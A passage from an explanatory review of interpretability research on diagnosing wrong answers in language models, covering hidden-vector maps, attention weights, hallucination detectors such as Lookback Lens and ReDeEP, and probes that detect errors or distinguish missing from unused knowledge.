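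A single token can distort the whole map. In GPT-2's middle layers, van Aken and colleagues always got two clusters, the first token and everything else, and they had to leave that token out to see any other structure. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) offer a likely explanation in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*. In the newer models they examined, the first token's vector grows to 1,000 to 10,000 times its earlier length, then shrinks again near the last layer. If one vector is 1,000 times as long as each of 199 others, it accounts for more than 99.9% of their total squared length, so PCA's main axis separates that token from the rest.

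Simplified vectors may also be least faithful on unusual inputs, where errors are often most interesting. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to match brackets and reduced the keys and queries in one layer to four dimensions. The reduced model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns, but it often failed on new patterns where the original still succeeded. *VisBERT* avoids part of this problem by fitting PCA separately to each question.

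The clusters may still be real. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) warns that a consistent pattern in BERT's vectors can be illusory and recommends testing on several datasets, and the four phases did appear in three very different ones. But even a real cluster may have no effect on the answer. The question's tokens might lie near the supporting fact only because the two share words, while the model finds the answer in another way. Testing this requires changing the vectors or the layers and checking whether the answer changes.

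### Phases in current language models

Later researchers have made such changes, though mostly in models that write text rather than select spans. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Changing the first layer ruined the models' performance. Changing the middle layers did much less harm, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. This is evidence against a strict pipeline in which each layer needs the finished result of the one before.

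Lad and colleagues proposed four stages: joining word pieces, building up features, forming a prediction and sharpening it. They say the boundaries are fuzzy and that processing may differ between kinds of token. Their stages don't correspond neatly to BERT's, and none of them is specifically about matching a question to a fact.

*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) gives more precise evidence for the joining of word pieces, using patching to trace it to layer 1 of Meta's Llama2-7B. Attention brings in information from the earlier pieces of a word, and the feed-forward update combines it with the last piece. The paper's probe on early layers distinguished successful from failed joins with an AUROC of 0.94–0.97. Such a probe might reveal errors that begin with a misread name, although a correctly joined word doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

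Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues instead divide the layers into three phases: mixing information between tokens (roughly the first 20% of layers), compression (up to 85%) and refinement. Compression means that the tokens' vectors, taken together, vary along very few directions. They prove that this must happen when one vector is enormous. When they removed the feed-forward update that enlarges the first token's vector in Llama3-8B, the compression disappeared. They didn't establish whether any particular answer depends on the compression.

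The phases also depend on the model's design. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (2026) finds the same three phases in a standard transformer, but suggests that some changes to the attention mechanism may make the compression less abrupt.

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that models answer multiple-choice questions in two phases. The valid options (A, B, C and D) rise to the top of the candidate list in the first half of the network, and the model chooses among them in the second half. To test this, the researchers took a vector from a run that classified a text as "positive" or "negative" and patched it into the same layer of a multiple-choice run. The model still answered with a letter after an early patch, but it answered "positive" or "negative" after a late one. A patch at the very end would have this effect in any model, so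 the informative result is the depth at which the switch happens.

A version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer located the switch without patching in three of the four models. It failed for Llama3-8B, where near-misses such as "neutral" or a lowercase letter were among the top candidates. Relying on the lens alone would have put the switch in the wrong place for that model.

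Gupta and colleagues also compared right and wrong answers to factual prompts. When the models answered correctly, the first token of a multi-token answer became the top-ranked token at a much later layer than a single-token answer did (around layer 25 rather than 15 in Pythia-6.9B). When they answered incorrectly, this delay disappeared on average. The researchers suspect that recalling a wrong fact takes less computation. But the right and wrong answers came from different questions, so the difference could also reflect how hard the facts were for the models to recall.

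Questions with several steps pose the clearest challenge to fixed phases. "What is the capital of the country where the author of *Emma* was born?" has three steps, whose answers are Jane Austen, England and London. If a model solved them in order, Austen should become readable in an earlier layer than London. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting hidden vectors into a separate prompt and letting the model put their content into words. The table gives the average earliest layer at which each entity was readable, for questions the models answered correctly.

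| Model | Steps | First linking entity, at the subject's last token | Final answer, at the question's last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama3-8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama3-8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama3-8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

By this comparison, the order reversed only for Llama3-8B on four-step questions, though the gap had nearly closed on three-step ones. Liu and colleagues suggest the model recalls likely answers early from the overall context, without first working through every link. A late or missing linking entity is therefore weak evidence of an error.

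The researchers also examined 1,294 cases in which Llama3-8B answered each single-step question correctly but got the combined question wrong, slightly more than the 1,214 in which it got everything right. In the failed runs, the later entities were less often readable in the early layers, and the final answer often failed to dominate in the late ones. The researchers attribute the errors to weak recall in the early layers and weak extraction in the late layers. But they ran their interventions only on correctly answered questions, so they haven't shown that strengthening either process would correct the wrong answers.

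## What attention scores show when an answer is wrong

Attention scores look easier to interpret than a map of hidden vectors, because finding most of the weight on the wrong sentence seems to explain a wrong answer. How well this method works depends largely on whether the researcher knows where the weight should have been.

### Attention to the sentence with the clue

*Comparing Attention-based Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Blohm, Jagfeld and colleagues, 2018) tests models on MovieQA, a set of 14,944 multiple-choice questions about 408 films. The models have to find each answer in a plot summary from Wikipedia. One question, "Where does Sam marry Rosie?", has the options Grey Havens, Gondor, the Shire, Erebor and Mordor. Human annotators had marked the sentences needed for each answer, usually just one, so the researchers knew which sentences the models should attend to.

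The comparison covered two non-transformer designs. A convolutional network detects patterns in short runs of neighbouring items, while a recurrent network processes the items in order and updates a running summary. Both compute an attention weight for every sentence. The table shows how often a marked sentence had the highest weight, averaged over nine models of each design.

| Questions | Convolutional | Recurrent |
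|---|---|---|
| All | 71.45% | 71.31% |
| Answered correctly | 80.86% | 79.35% |
| Answered wrongly | 35.73% | 34.49% |

These figures imply that the convolutional models answered about 79% of the questions correctly. They were wrong about 10% of the time when a marked sentence had the highest weight, and about 47% of the time otherwise. Predicting errors from whether this was the case alone would give an AUROC of about 0.73.

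The recurrent models were slightly more accurate than the convolutional ones and more robust to distraction. Adding ten misleading words to the end of the plot, taken mainly from the question and the wrong options, reduced accuracy to 14% for the convolutional models and 23% for the recurrent ones. Yet the two designs have almost identical values in the table, so this measurement doesn't help explain why the recurrent models work better.

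### Why the correlation doesn't show a cause

The misplaced attention could result from the wrong choice. Blohm and colleagues calculated each sentence's weight by averaging its attention from the question and its attention from the option the model had chosen. If a model picks Gondor for some unrelated reason, the sentence about Aragorn becoming King of Gondor will probably get more weight because it matches the chosen option. Comparing the weights for the correct option in right and wrong runs would avoid this problem.

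The difficulty of the question could also affect both the attention and the answer. If the clue's wording in the plot is very different from the question's, the model may have trouble both finding the sentence and using it. In that case, moving the attention to the right sentence wouldn't necessarily correct the answer. The marked sentence already had the highest weight in more than a third of the errors.

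Blohm and colleagues also deleted the sentence with the highest weight and ran the models again. Accuracy fell to about 32%, compared with 20% for guessing. The models clearly depend on that sentence, but any reader would too. One of the researchers tried 20 questions without the sentence that held the answer and got 55% right. The deletion also reveals little about the errors, since most of the answers it changed had been correct. A better test would be to shift attention to the marked sentence in failed runs and check whether the answers improve, or to disable individual heads.

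### The dispute over attention as an explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged the common practice of reading attention weights as reasons for a prediction in *Attention is not Explanation*. They first compared the weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in the word's vector, and leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. Attention did not correlate strongly with either measure, although the two agreed well with each other, as Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) point out in *Attention is not not Explanation*.

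Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights inside trained models. They shuffled the weights at random, and also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that left the prediction almost the same. They found many such alternatives. They argued that a heat map hardly explains a prediction if the model makes the same prediction with the weight on quite different words.

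The attention formula makes this result less surprising, because different weights can give the same output. Suppose three tokens have the single-number values 1, 3 and 2. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. Real value vectors are longer, but if they have d components and a head draws on more than d + 1 tokens, other weights always exist that give exactly the same output.

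When a text repeats information, different attention weights can also lead to the same answer. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) illustrates the dispute with a passage in which one sentence says John travelled to the garden and another says Sandra did. A model could take the answer "garden" from either sentence.

A search can find different attention weights that give the same prediction, but a trained model computes its weights from the text and might never produce those alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained new models to match the original predictions with attention as different as possible. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), they found that the alternative weights worked less reliably than the learned ones and concluded that attention could still be a valid explanation. They tested this training only on classification.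 When *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the same training to question answering, the training failed to produce different attention patterns. This is only one attempt, but it suggests that attention weights may be less interchangeable in question answering than in classification.

The dispute matters most for diagnosing errors when a researcher wants to explain a single wrong answer from its heat map. Even if attention scores don't explain individual answers, they could still predict errors over thousands of questions, as they did on MovieQA.

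### Large weights with small effects

A token's contribution to a head's output is its weight times its value. A high weight on a small value therefore changes little. Take the earlier example of "capital", "Poland" and the question mark, but suppose that the value of "Poland" is (0, 0.1) instead of (0, 10):

| Token | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.24 | (4, 0) | (0.98, 0) |
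| Poland | 0.67 | (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.07) |
| ? | 0.09 | (1, 1) | (0.09, 0.09) |

"Poland" now has the highest weight and the smallest contribution. In a real transformer, another matrix transforms each value before the head adds it to the running vector, as the formulas in *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) show. Researchers should therefore compare tokens' contributions by the lengths of these weighted, transformed values.

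Some tokens also receive a lot of attention without contributing much content. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when nothing in the text is useful to it. In many language models, much of this spare weight goes to the first token, whose enormous vector Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured. Suppose a head puts 0.90 on the first token, 0.06 on the right sentence and 0.04 on a wrong one. Neither sentence stands out on a heat map, though the right one has 60% of the remaining weight. Leaving out the first token and rescaling the other weights makes this visible, but it also makes a nearly idle head look as active as any other.

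Averaging over heads can hide differences as well. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) compared a model's attention when it failed and when it succeeded at answering questions without using a forbidden word. On average, the forbidden word got a weight of 0.011 in failures and 0.012 in successes, while the words "Do not" got 0.006 in both. These averages can't rule out a large difference in a few heads, because hundreds of other heads would dilute it. The paper also describes attention as a "routing" signal that doesn't directly show which information the model uses.

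### Attention to the passage and to the model's own text

Models that write free text can draw on what they have already written as well as on the passage. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, used the balance between the two to detect statements that the passage doesn't support. For every head and every new token, they calculated

lookback ratio = A(passage) / (A(passage) + A(own text))

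where A is the average attention weight per token. Suppose a head puts a total of 0.6 on a 100-token passage and 0.4 on 20 tokens of its own text. The averages are 0.006 and 0.02, so the ratio is 0.23. The first token counts as part of the passage here. If it alone had 0.5 of the 0.6, leaving it out would cut the ratio to 0.05.

The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 has 1,024 heads, so it produces 1,024 ratios for each new token. Chuang and colleagues averaged each head's ratio over a stretch of text and trained a logistic regression on the averages to predict whether that stretch was supported. They used 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to Natural Questions, a set of questions with supplied documents. OpenAI's GPT-4o labeled the unsupported parts, and its labels matched human judgments 97% of the time on a sample of 70 summaries.

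They compared the detector with probes on hidden vectors. The table gives the AUROC of each, using layer 28 for the hidden vectors.

| Training → test | Text to judge | Lookback Lens | Hidden vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions → questions | marked spans | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| Summaries → summaries | marked spans | 0.888 | 0.833 |
| Questions → summaries | marked spans | 0.853 | 0.836 |
| Summaries → questions | marked spans | 0.820 | 0.847 |
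| Questions → questions | 8-token chunks | 0.871 | 0.973 |
| Summaries → summaries | 8-token chunks | 0.853 | 0.952 |
| Questions → summaries | 8-token chunks | 0.661 | 0.577 |
| Summaries → questions | 8-token chunks | 0.660 | 0.588 |

Marked spans give the detector the start and end of each suspicious stretch, which it wouldn't have in normal use, so the results for fixed chunks are more realistic. With fixed chunks, the detector using hidden vectors did much better on a familiar task, while the one using attention did better on a new task but still reached only 0.66.

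For some heads, errors were more likely when the head paid more attention to the passage, so a low ratio is not in itself a sign of error. Chuang and colleagues suspect that these heads keep the answer consistent with what the model has already written, but they didn't test this. The useful information was also spread across many heads. A detector that used only the ten most influential heads scored 0.712 when trained on questions and tested on summaries, compared with 0.853 for all 1,024. A detected error therefore doesn't show that the model ignored the passage.

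Using the detector to choose among eight possible continuations at each step raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 71.2% to 74.2%. A classifier that uses only the text also reached 74.2%, though it had been trained on about 731,000 examples. The improvement is therefore not evidence that attention contains information missing from the text.

Lookback Lens is hard to transfer to other models because the heads are in no standard order. Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *LEMON*, compared Llama 2 with Mistral, another 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers of 32 heads. For one unsupported token, the ratios at matching positions had a correlation of just 0.04. The researchers then trained detectors on five models and tested them on a sixth, repeating this for every model:

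| Detector | Average AUROC on the unseen model |
|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 0.515 |
| Lookback Lens after matching up the heads | 0.571 |
| Token probabilities | 0.598 |
| LEMON without token probabilities | 0.656 |
| LEMON | 0.694 |

LEMON is a network whose output doesn't depend on the order of the heads within a layer. Its advantage over Lookback Lens shows that different models share some attention patterns when they make errors. LEMON also worked on closed-book questions, with an average AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.538 for token probabilities. Those questions have no passage, so LEMON must detect something other than failure to use the evidence.

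### ReDeEP and its later tests

Sun and colleagues built ReDeEP to detect errors that a model makes even though the supplied documents are accurate. They suspected that in these cases the model relies too little on the documents and too much on its stored knowledge, so they measured its use of each separately.

An attention head's context score is based on the 10% of document tokens to which the head gives the most weight. The score is the cosine similarity between the average of these tokens' final-layer vectors and the final-layer vector of the token at which the model is writing. The score is therefore calculated from hidden vectors, with attention weights used only to select the document tokens.

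For stored knowledge, they apply the logit lens just before and just after a feed-forward update. The knowledge score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of word probabilities, a measure of difference that is 0 when they are identical. ReDeEP then combines the scores:

suspicion = α × (sum of knowledge scores) − β × (sum of context scores)

The sums cover selected layers and heads, and α and β are positive numbers tuned on data. The result is averaged over the answer's tokens. A second version uses chunks of text instead of single tokens. On RAGTruth, a hand-labelled collection of text that language models wrote from supplied material, the AUROC for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was 0.733 with the token version and 0.746 with the chunk version.

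Sun and colleagues also looked at where this model's attention went when it made errors. GPT-4o judged the most attended piece of the document relevant to the error in 77.5% of cases. Sun and colleagues concluded that the model usually finds the right information but loses it later. This seems to contradict the 35% from MovieQA, but the models, tasks and definitions of relevance all differ. Sun and colleagues give no comparable figure for correct answers, so the 77.5% doesn't show whether attention differs when the model is wrong.

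ReDeEP's own scores turned out to be much weaker than they looked. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, split the RAGTruth results for the same Llama 2 model by task:

| Task | Share of responses with errors | ReDeEP's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Describing structured data | 86% | 0.395 |
| Question answering | 52% | 0.636 |
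| Summarizing | 46% | 0.577 |
| All three together | – | 0.732 |

ReDeEP's AUROC is higher for all tasks combined than for any one task. This is possible because errors are so common in the data-description task that a detector can do well just by recognizing the task. A rule that labelled every data description wrong and everything else right had an AUROC of 0.712, nearly as high as ReDeEP's. On question answering alone, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.636. With the same settings it used on RAGTruth, its AUROC fell to 0.516 on SQuAD, little better than guessing.

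ReDeEP also performs worse on long documents. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on TRIVIA+, a new benchmark with documents of up to 94,000 characters. Its AUROC was 0.593 with the smaller Llama 2 model reading the responses and 0.600 with the larger one, compared with 0.737 and 0.727 on RAGTruth. A simple prompt asking Claude Sonnet 3.5 to judge the answers scored 0.766 on TRIVIA+.

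Part of the fall in AUROC from 0.737 to 0.593 came from a lack of memory. The number of attention scores grows with the square of the text's length, and 14% of the responses were too long for the smaller model on a 95-gigabyte processor. Chen and colleagues gave these responses a neutral score of 0.5. If comparisons involving them were no better than chance, that would lower the AUROC only to about 0.68, so most of the fall must have another cause.

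Newer detectors that use more of the model's internal values do better on RAGTruth. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) reports AUROCs 6.5 to 10.3 points above ReDeEP's for detectors that run the text through a separate model. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports an AUROC above 0.80 for a method that breaks hidden vectors down into simpler features. Both papers compare their detectors with ReDeEP's combined score, so recognizing the task could account for some of these detectors' success too.

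### Sharp attention in vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images. They divide an image into small patches and process these much like text tokens, so a heat map can show how much attention each part of the image receives. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, May 2026) tested the common assumption that an answer is more likely to be correct when the map is sharply focused. The tests used three open models, LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

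They averaged the attention on each patch over all heads and answer tokens, which gave one map per layer. They then measured the map's spatial entropy:

entropy = −Σ m log m

Here m is a patch's share of the attention, and the sum runs over all patches. Entropy is 0 if one patch has all the attention, and log 4 (about 1.39) if four patches share it equally. The researchers also counted the separate regions among the most attended patches.

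On 3,090 questions, neither entropy nor the number of regions predicted whether the answer was right. Their correlations with correctness were −0.012 and 0.001, and the 95% confidence intervals stayed within 0.05 of zero. A classifier trained on 11 such features was right 52–55% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The next table compares detectors by AUROC on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the picture. The detector in the fourth row requires ten sampled answers per question, so it takes ten times as much compute.

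| Detector | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and regions of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Probe on the best layer's hidden vectors | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |

The probe's advantage was less consistent elsewhere. Across four benchmarks and three models, it beat the answer's probability in 7 of 12 comparisons.

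The attention maps did contain some information about errors. Mann and colleagues trained a network on labelled answers, using LLaVA's complete maps from all 32 layers as input, and it scored 0.725. This is far below the hidden-vector probe's 0.956, but it means that entropy and region counts discard useful information.

Hiding the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. These drops would be more informative if compared with the effect of hiding the same number of other patches. Mann and colleagues also disabled the hidden-vector components on which their probe relied most. In LLaVA, disabling the top five cut accuracy on 200 questions from 54.5% to 52.5%, while disabling five random ones had no effect. Disabling roughly half of one layer's components had little effect on the other two models. The researchers infer that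 LLaVA relies on a few components in its late layers, but the evidence is weak because LLaVA lost only four correct answers in this test.

In a sample of LLaVA's answers, attention was tightly focused on the relevant object in about 15% of the failures. For example, the model's attention was concentrated on a chair, but it still answered "No" when asked whether there was one. Attention was scattered in about 22% of the correct answers. Most of those questions were about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day, so there was no single place to focus on.

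Mann and colleagues say that these two patterns explain the near-zero correlation, but the percentages alone don't explain it. If all the other failures had scattered attention and all the other correct answers had focused attention, attention would be scattered in 85% of failures and only 22% of correct answers. Scattered attention would then detect errors well, with an AUROC of about 0.8. A near-zero correlation requires focused attention to be about equally common in right and wrong answers, so many of the failures probably had attention that was neither clearly focused nor clearly scattered.

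The result also doesn't contradict the one from MovieQA. Blohm and colleagues measured whether attention was in the right place, while Mann and colleagues measured how concentrated it was, and attention can be highly concentrated on the wrong object. Even well-placed attention doesn't guarantee a right answer. In a picture of three baseball players, LLaVA's attention formed three separate regions, but the model answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92.

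### When attention is useful

Attention scores are most useful for diagnosis when someone has marked the evidence, as in MovieQA or the supporting facts of HotpotQA. The scores can then help a researcher choose the next experiment. If the model gave the marked sentence little weight, the researcher could delete the sentence that got more weight and see whether the answer improves. If the marked sentence already had most of the weight, they should check what happens to its information in later layers.

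The comparison should include correct answers to similar questions, with the evidence at a similar position, since models often make poor use of evidence in the middle of long passages. It should also treat each attention head separately and measure contributions as well as attention weights.

People can easily misread a heat map when the evidence isn't marked. They tend to decide what the model should have focused on after seeing its answer, and they may find a plausible explanation for almost any map. The risk is greatest for questions about a whole passage or image, where the right answer doesn't depend on any one place.

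## Probes that detect errors and tell kinds of error apart

A trained probe can detect patterns in hidden vectors that don't appear on a two-dimensional map or in attention scores. Most error probes only separate right answers from wrong ones, but some researchers have also tried to separate errors by kind.

### Which token to probe

A language model answering freely may write "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Every token in that sentence has a hidden vector after every layer, so a researcher has to choose which tokens' vectors to use. Earlier probes mostly used the last token of the response or of the question. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used the exact answer tokens, which determine whether the answer is right and in this example are the tokens of "Hartford".

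They tested Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a base version and an "instruct" version trained to follow instructions. The ten datasets covered trivia, questions with a passage, arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and film reviews, most with 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples. The procedure had four steps:

1. The model answered each question in its own words, always choosing the most probable next token.
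2. A program compared the answer with the reference answer and marked it right or wrong.
3. The program located the exact answer in the response. If the reference answer didn't appear there, a language model extracted the short answer instead.
4. A logistic regression learned to predict the mark from one token's vector at one layer. The researchers chose the layer on separate validation questions.

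The table gives AUROCs for the instruct version of Mistral-7B. In Winobias, the model must work out which of two people a pronoun refers to, and the correct answer often goes against a gender stereotype.

| Detector | TriviaQA | Winobias | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest output score among the exact answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Probe on the last token of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
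| Probe on the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe on the last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Probing at the exact answer made a large difference. In nearly all the models and datasets, the probes did well right after the question, got worse as the response went on, and did best at the exact answer. The probes' advantage over the model's output was less consistent. For the base version of Mistral-7B, token probabilities did as well as the probe on TriviaQA (0.85 against 0.84). *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) examines how much information hidden vectors add to the output.

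### What a high AUROC establishes

An AUROC of 0.85 establishes that the vectors of right and wrong answers differ systematically, at least on questions like those used in training. The number of errors that a user would catch also depends on the cut-off and on how common errors are. Suppose the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.85. A cut-off that catches 80% of the wrong answers then also flags about 27% of the right ones:

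| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 370 (as for the instruct Mistral on TriviaQA) | 296 | 168 | 64% |
| 50 | 40 | 253 | 14% |

The same probe would therefore be much less useful on a model that rarely makes mistakes.

Probe accuracy also needs to be compared with a simple baseline. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) used the vector of the first output token to predict whether six models' answers were correct, with an accuracy of about 75%. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, the accuracy was 75.9%, but always predicting "correct" would have scored 69.9%. The margin was larger for Qwen 2.5 7B, at 78.2% against 56.7%.

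A probe can also reach a high AUROC by detecting hard questions. Orgad and colleagues' probe on the last token of the question scored 0.76 on TriviaQA, before the model had generated any of its answer. Such a probe can identify questions the model is likely to get wrong, but its score is the same whichever answer follows. The exact answer token's vector also carries information about the question, so part of the 0.85 may reflect question difficulty too. One way to rule this out is to compare several answers to the same question.

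### Error types from 30 answers

Orgad and colleagues had the models answer each TriviaQA question 30 times, picking each token at random according to its probability. They grouped the questions by how the answers varied. For each group, they trained a probe to distinguish its questions from all the others, using only the vectors from the model's non-random answer.

| Type | Definition | AUROC across the four models |
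|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | Declines at least half the time | 0.85–0.88 |
| Consistently correct | Right at least half the time | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | The same wrong answer at least half the time | 0.59–0.67 |
| Two competing answers | A right and a wrong answer at least 5 times each, with counts at most 5 apart | 0.61–0.68 |
| Many answers | More than 10 different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

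For example, when asked which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000, the instruct Mistral answered "Caerleon" 29 times and the correct "Blaenavon" once. When asked who wrote the 2013 novel *The Kill List*, it gave 22 different names, including the correct one, Frederick Forsyth, once. The types can overlap, because a model may give one wrong answer 15 times and a dozen different answers in the other 15 attempts.

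The probes did worst on consistent errors, where they would be most useful. If a model answers "Caerleon" 29 times out of 30, asking again wouldn't reveal the error, and a probe with an AUROC of 0.59–0.67 isn't much help either. Consistent errors were easier to detect in arithmetic (0.69–0.91) and Winobias (0.79–0.90). The good result for "consistently correct" is less informative than it looks, because the model's ordinary answers to those questions are nearly all right, so the probe is mostly detecting errors again. Orgad and colleagues report no baseline that uses only the model's outputs to predict the error types. Token probabilities would probably identify many of the questions with more than ten different answers.

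They next used the error probe to choose among the 30 answers. The table shows the instruct Mistral's accuracy on TriviaQA.

| Questions | Ordinary answer | Random pick from the 30 | Most frequent answer | Probe's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |
| Mostly correct | 88% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Mostly one wrong answer, but right at least once | 11% | 15% | 0% | 53% |
| Two competing answers | 32% | 45% | 50% | 78% |
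| Many answers, right at least once | 23% | 19% | 38% | 56% |

Question difficulty can't explain these gains, because all 30 answers are to the same question. But the jump from 15% to 53% is partly due to a weak comparison. A random pick from the 30 would be the wrong answer, "Caerleon", 29 times out of 30, whereas a random choice between the two different answers would be right half the time. The row for two competing answers is stronger evidence, because the right and wrong answers in that row were about equally frequent. Those errors look like readout problems, since the hidden vectors distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. The overall gain didn't appear in every model. For the base Mistral, the probe's picks were right 62% of the time and the model's ordinary answers 63%.

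*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one test with about 50 possible answers, a linear probe on the last layer found the correct answer in 73.9% of the runs that the model got wrong. Guessing would succeed about 2% of the time. The information was therefore still present in the model at the end of the run, but only an intervention could show whether the model could use it.

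### Transfer between tasks

Orgad and colleagues also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the others. Most of the AUROCs were above 0.5, but the scoring method meant that none could be lower. If a probe ranked answers the wrong way round and scored 0.3, they recorded it as 0.7, on the grounds that a reversed signal is still a signal. A user who didn't know the signal was reversed would get misleading warnings.

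When Orgad and colleagues subtracted the AUROC of the best output baseline from that of probes tested on a dataset they weren't trained on, little remained. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that require similar skills, such as TriviaQA and a set of questions about film roles. The researchers conclude that models have several skill-specific signals of correctness and no universal one. Alternatively, each probe may have partly learned features of its own dataset that have little to do with correctness.

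In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble with more realistic test material. They partly confirmed earlier findings that hidden vectors distinguish true statements from false ones, but found it hard to extend those findings to text the models had generated themselves. A probe therefore needs testing on the task it is meant for, even if it did very well on others.

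### Missing and unused knowledge

Even a perfect error detector wouldn't show whether a model lacked a fact or had failed to use it. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separated the two cases by asking each closed-book question six times, once with the model choosing the most probable token at each step and five times with some randomness in the choice. They counted the correct answer as known if the model gave it all six times and as missing if it never did, and they left out the questions in between.

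They then asked the known questions again with four other prompts:

- The truthful prompt asks for factual and precise answers.
- In the persona prompt, an invented character asks for help with hard questions.
- The Alice and Bob prompt contains typos and describes a weak student, Bob, who needs only half marks to pass.
- The snowballing prompt starts with three wrong answers to other questions, such as "helium" for the element with the symbol H.

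A wrong answer to a known question counts as unused knowledge. The table shows how often this happened.

| Model and dataset | Truthful | Persona | Alice and Bob | Snowballing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, TriviaQA | 4.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 15.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Natural Questions | 8.2% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 5.3% | 4.9% | 6.2% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 11.9% | 12.6% | 13.9% | 15.7% |
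| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 4.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 18.3% |
| Mistral 7B, Natural Questions | 9.7% | 12.5% | 12.3% | 21.8% |

Even the truthful prompt caused errors. For example, it led Llama to change its answer for the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. The wording may not be the only reason, because this prompt included one worked example and the original had three.

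Newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, also leave knowledge unused, as Hu and colleagues found with their questions about pairs of scientists.

Simhi and colleagues then tried to correct the errors by adding an instruction to be factual and precise "regardless of any issues in the text". This corrected 9% to 51% of the errors that models made despite having the knowledge, depending on the model, dataset and prompt. When the model lacked the knowledge, the instruction corrected at most 3.2% of the errors. They conclude that a model with missing knowledge has to consult an outside source or decline to answer.

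The gap partly follows from the definitions. The model had already answered the known questions correctly six times out of six, so almost any change to the prompt should bring back some right answers. Simhi and colleagues found that other wordings worked just as well. *HACK* (2025) found the same contrast without changing the prompt. Adding a learned vector to the model's hidden vectors helped more when the model had the knowledge, in all the models and settings tested.

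The vectors contain some information about the kind of error, but not enough to diagnose a single wrong answer with confidence. Simhi and colleagues trained a linear probe to sort answers into three equally common groups: right answers, errors from unused knowledge and errors from missing knowledge. Its accuracy in the highest layer was 60–70% with the snowballing prompt and about 50% with the others, compared with 33% for guessing. The data included no half-known facts, which would probably be harder to classify.

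Different models failed to use their knowledge on different questions. On TriviaQA, any two models both knew about 80% of the questions that at least one of them knew, but their errors on the questions both knew overlapped by only 10–36%. A faulty answer key would tend to produce the same errors in every model, so it can't account for most of these errors.

The small overlap also means a probe needs training on the errors of the model it will monitor. Many researchers train probes on ready-made pairs of right and wrong answers, but in this study those probes were worse at detecting unused knowledge than probes trained on the model's own errors.

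### Wrong answers that look like right ones

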